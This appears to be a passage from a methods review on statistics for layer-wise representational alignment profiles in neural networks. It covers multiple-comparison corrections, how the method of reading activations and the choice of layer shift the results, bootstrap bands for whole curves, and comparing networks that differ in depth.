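Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false positives among significant layers, but guarantees nothing about any particular layer. Suppose 20 of 32 layers clearly match the hypothesis, the other 12 are unrelated to it, and errors are independent. On average, fewer than 2% of the significant layers would be false positives, but a third of such studies would mark at least one unrelated layer as significant. A max-statistic threshold is stricter and aims to keep the chance of even one false positive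 at 5%.

When errors are correlated across layers, false positives tend to appear together, so most studies have none and a few have several in neighbouring layers. A run of significant neighbouring layers is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of significant results from separate experiments.

The correction made no difference to Cacioli's conclusion, since every test at the primary layers gave p < 0.001. These results would be significant even under the much stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of layers. But the logarithmic hypothesis and the additive mixture both passed at every primary layer, so we can't use these tests to choose between them.

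Cacioli also ran a regression that comes closer to a direct comparison. At each primary layer, it predicted the network's distances from the logarithmic distances, then added a term for a difference in the number of digits. The term explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance on average, depending on the model, and was significant at every primary layer. The added variance is informative, but the significance test treats the 136 distances among 17 numbers as independent. Each number appears in 16 of those distances, so the p-values are too small to take at face value.

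### How reading the activations moves the peak

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared how eight language models use words with how they represent them. They gave each model a noun and 16 others, and asked it to pick the two most closely related to the first. They repeated this for 5,000 nouns and used the model's choices to build a table of similarities between the nouns. They then correlated this table with the similarities between the nouns' activations at each layer.

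The researchers read the activations in four ways. One averaged a noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. The other three each used a single prompt, which was either a question about the noun's meaning or the instructions for one of two word-association tasks. With each single prompt, the match peaked on average about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% for the ordinary sentences.

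The change affected the peak and also the average correlation in the early and middle layers, which was 0.47 for the single prompts and 0.31 for ordinary sentences. A researcher who tried only one method could have concluded that word meaning is strongest early in the network or late in it, depending on the method.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences mixes different senses and topics and dilutes the signal from the word itself. Another possible reason for the early peak is that one of the prompts repeats instructions from the task that produced the similarities. This can't be the whole explanation, since the question about meaning also gives an early peak. Neither depth is the true location of word meaning, because an average over many sentences describes a word's typical use, a direct question describes the word when it is the topic, and a network may represent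 these at different depths.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found the same problem in a larger set of features. They tried to predict 58 psychological properties of words from the activations of ten models, using three methods of reading the activations. The apparent depth of a property depended strongly on the method. The order in which properties peaked was more stable, and properties of word form and vocabulary peaked earlier than those related to experience and emotion. A claim that one property peaks before another may therefore be safer than a claim about a specific layer.

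### A layer fixed in advance

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the untrained network scored 0.053 at the early layer assigned to V1 in advance and 0.102 at its best layer. The network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022 at the assigned layer, which was also its best. Choosing the best layer for each network therefore increased the untrained network's lead from 0.031 to 0.080.

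Noise from the search can explain little of that increase. The search covered at most five layers, and the confidence interval for the score at the assigned layer implies a standard error of about 0.008. Under the formula for independent layers, noise of that size would raise the maximum by less than 0.01. Choosing the layer on held-out images would probably have led to the same late layer. Assigning the layer in advance gave a different result because it ruled out that late layer, which is an implausible counterpart to V1. Neither held-out data nor a permutation test would have ruled it out.

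The result at the assigned layer had other weaknesses, and the study now opens with a note that its central finding is not robust. The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on images 224 pixels wide. In a follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the untrained network's lead at the assigned layer was 0.030 at 224 pixels and −0.001 at 32. When each network used its best layer, the lead at 32 pixels was 0.011. A single brightness value for each image matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054.

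How the data were prepared mattered even more. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) kept the assigned layer and varied the distance measure and how the network's units and the voxels were standardised, which gave 28 distinct analyses of the same scans. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained network was clearly ahead in 9, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. When Leutenegger used regression to predict the voxels from the layer's activations, the trained network was ahead at every setting. In a second dataset with eight people, prepared in its usual way, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

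Leutenegger traces the untrained network's lead to a pattern of voxel responses common to all images. If the analysis leaves this pattern in, the distances between images mostly reflect how strongly V1 responds to each one. Removing the pattern reduced the lead in the original scans from 0.030 to 0.005. The comparison of 0.053 with 0.022 is therefore poor evidence that training makes a network less like V1, though it is still good evidence that the choice of layer can change a gap.

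The layer assigned in advance can also be the wrong one. For the next visual area, V2, the original study used the same early layer as for V1. With that layer, backpropagation scored 0.012 and feedback alignment, another learning method, scored 0.004. With the following layer assigned to V2 instead, backpropagation scored lower than feedback alignment. The untrained network scored higher than backpropagation under both assignments.

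When two assignments are defensible, it is sensible to report both. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* goes further by fixing the second-to-last layer for its main analyses and repeating several of them across the network's depth. Fixed depths can also reveal trends that don't appear in the maximum. Shi and colleagues found rising trends at two fixed depths in models whose corrected maxima showed none.

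### A separate hypothesis that picks the layer

If researchers have no reason to choose a particular layer in advance, they can use another dataset or hypothesis to select one. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* compares eight language models with the brain activity of 25 people solving puzzles based on eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC. For each model, the researchers used the layer that best separated the patterns, as measured by a reference representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). They then averaged the activations for each pattern and compared the distances among the eight patterns with those in the brain recordings.

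The choice of layer didn't depend on the brain data, so the search couldn't select a layer for its chance resemblance to them. The reference RDM also puts all 28 pairs of different patterns at the same distance, so it doesn't specify which patterns should be closest to each other. A layer that scores well on it has no built-in advantage in the brain comparison. The search over layers therefore doesn't inflate the brain score, although a different layer might match the brain better.

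The match with the reference RDM is still a maximum over layers. In the study, this maximum has a correlation of 0.71 with puzzle accuracy across the eight models. The more accurate models are also the largest and generally have more layers, so searching over more layers could contribute to that correlation. The contribution is probably small with 400 puzzles, but reporting the reference score on held-out puzzles would show whether it is.

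The brain correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was significant. That isn't surprising with only eight patterns. If 30% of the variance in both RDMs came from some patterns being farther from the rest, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.19 according to the variance formula.

The correlations were around zero or negative for two other kinds of brain recording, and the researchers see this contrast as a sign of real alignment. A test across the eight models found these differences highly significant. But all eight models were compared with the same brain RDMs, and the models' RDMs looked very similar. The eight results may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and a chance match with a single brain RDM could produce them all.

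### How to report a profile

A useful report of a profile contains:

- every location the researcher tried, including token positions, prompts and distance measures that don't appear in the main plot;
- an uncertainty band that holds for the whole curve;
- a baseline curve from an untrained network, and a max-statistic threshold for the claim that a match exists at all;
- the difference between rival hypotheses at each layer, with a band of its own.

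Most published bands hold for one layer at a time. If 32 layers have independent errors and each has a 95% interval, the chance that all the intervals contain their true scores is only 19%. The bootstrap can produce a band for the whole curve:

1. Resample the stimuli and recompute the score at every layer, leaving out pairs made of two copies of the same stimulus.
2. At each layer, take the change from the original score and divide it by that layer's standard error.
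3. Keep the largest change in either direction across all layers.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and find the value c that 95% of these maxima don't exceed.
5. Draw the band c standard errors above and below the original curve.

For a single layer, c is about 1.96. For 32 layers, it is about 2.5 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, and about 3.2 if the errors are independent. The bootstrap works for the kind of maximum in step 3, although it fails for the raw best-layer score. With very few stimuli, such as Cacioli's 17 numbers, the band would probably be too wide.

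The difference between two hypotheses needs its own band because they share errors. In the made-up table, the early hypothesis leads the late one by 0.20, 0.23 and 0.16 at layers 1 to 3. The difference is 0.03 at layer 4, −0.09 at layer 5, and between −0.18 and −0.22 at the last three layers. If each difference has a standard error of 0.05 and c is 2.5, the band extends 0.125 on either side of it. The early hypothesis is then better at layers 1 to 3 and the late one at layers 6 to 8, while layers 4 and 5 remain undecided.

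### Readers still look for the peak

Readers can still quote the highest point of a profile that is published in full. A band for the whole curve also gives a valid interval for the true score of the best layer. The interval runs from the highest point of the band's lower edge to the highest point of its upper edge. If the peak is 0.30, the standard error is 0.03 at every layer, and the band extends c = 2.5 standard errors either side of the curve, the interval runs from 0.225 to 0.375. It is wider than necessary but stays valid however many layers are nearly tied.

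Researchers can also choose in advance a summary that weights every layer equally, such as Cacioli's mean lead across the primary layers. Averaging doesn't favour layers that score well because of noise, but the result depends on which layers count as primary, so the researcher has to fix those beforehand too.

### Depths that don't match across networks

Profiles from several networks are hard to combine because the networks differ in depth. Schiekiera and colleagues studied eight models with 28 to 42 layers. When they averaged the profiles by layer number, the match for ordinary sentences peaked at layer 42, but only Gemma has that many layers, so that peak describes a single model. All eight models contribute to the average up to layer 28, but only four do from layer 33 to layer 40. An average curve can rise just because low-scoring models drop out, even if no model's own curve rises.

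Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, avoids this problem but creates others. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, the last two measured depths are one layer apart in models with 12 layers and four layers apart in models with 32 or 40. A change in the final two or three layers would look more gradual in the shallower models, because a measured layer could fall partway through the change.

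*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) divides each network into eight segments of equal relative depth and averages the scores within each segment. Unlike taking the best layer in each segment, averaging doesn't inflate the scores of deeper networks, but it can hide a narrow match in them. If one layer scores 0.30 and the others 0.10, its segment averages 0.20 in a 16-layer network and 0.13 in a 48-layer one. Even without averaging, layers at the same relative depth aren't necessarily at the same stage of processing, so a difference between two networks at their midpoints may only mean that one reaches the same representation a few layers later.
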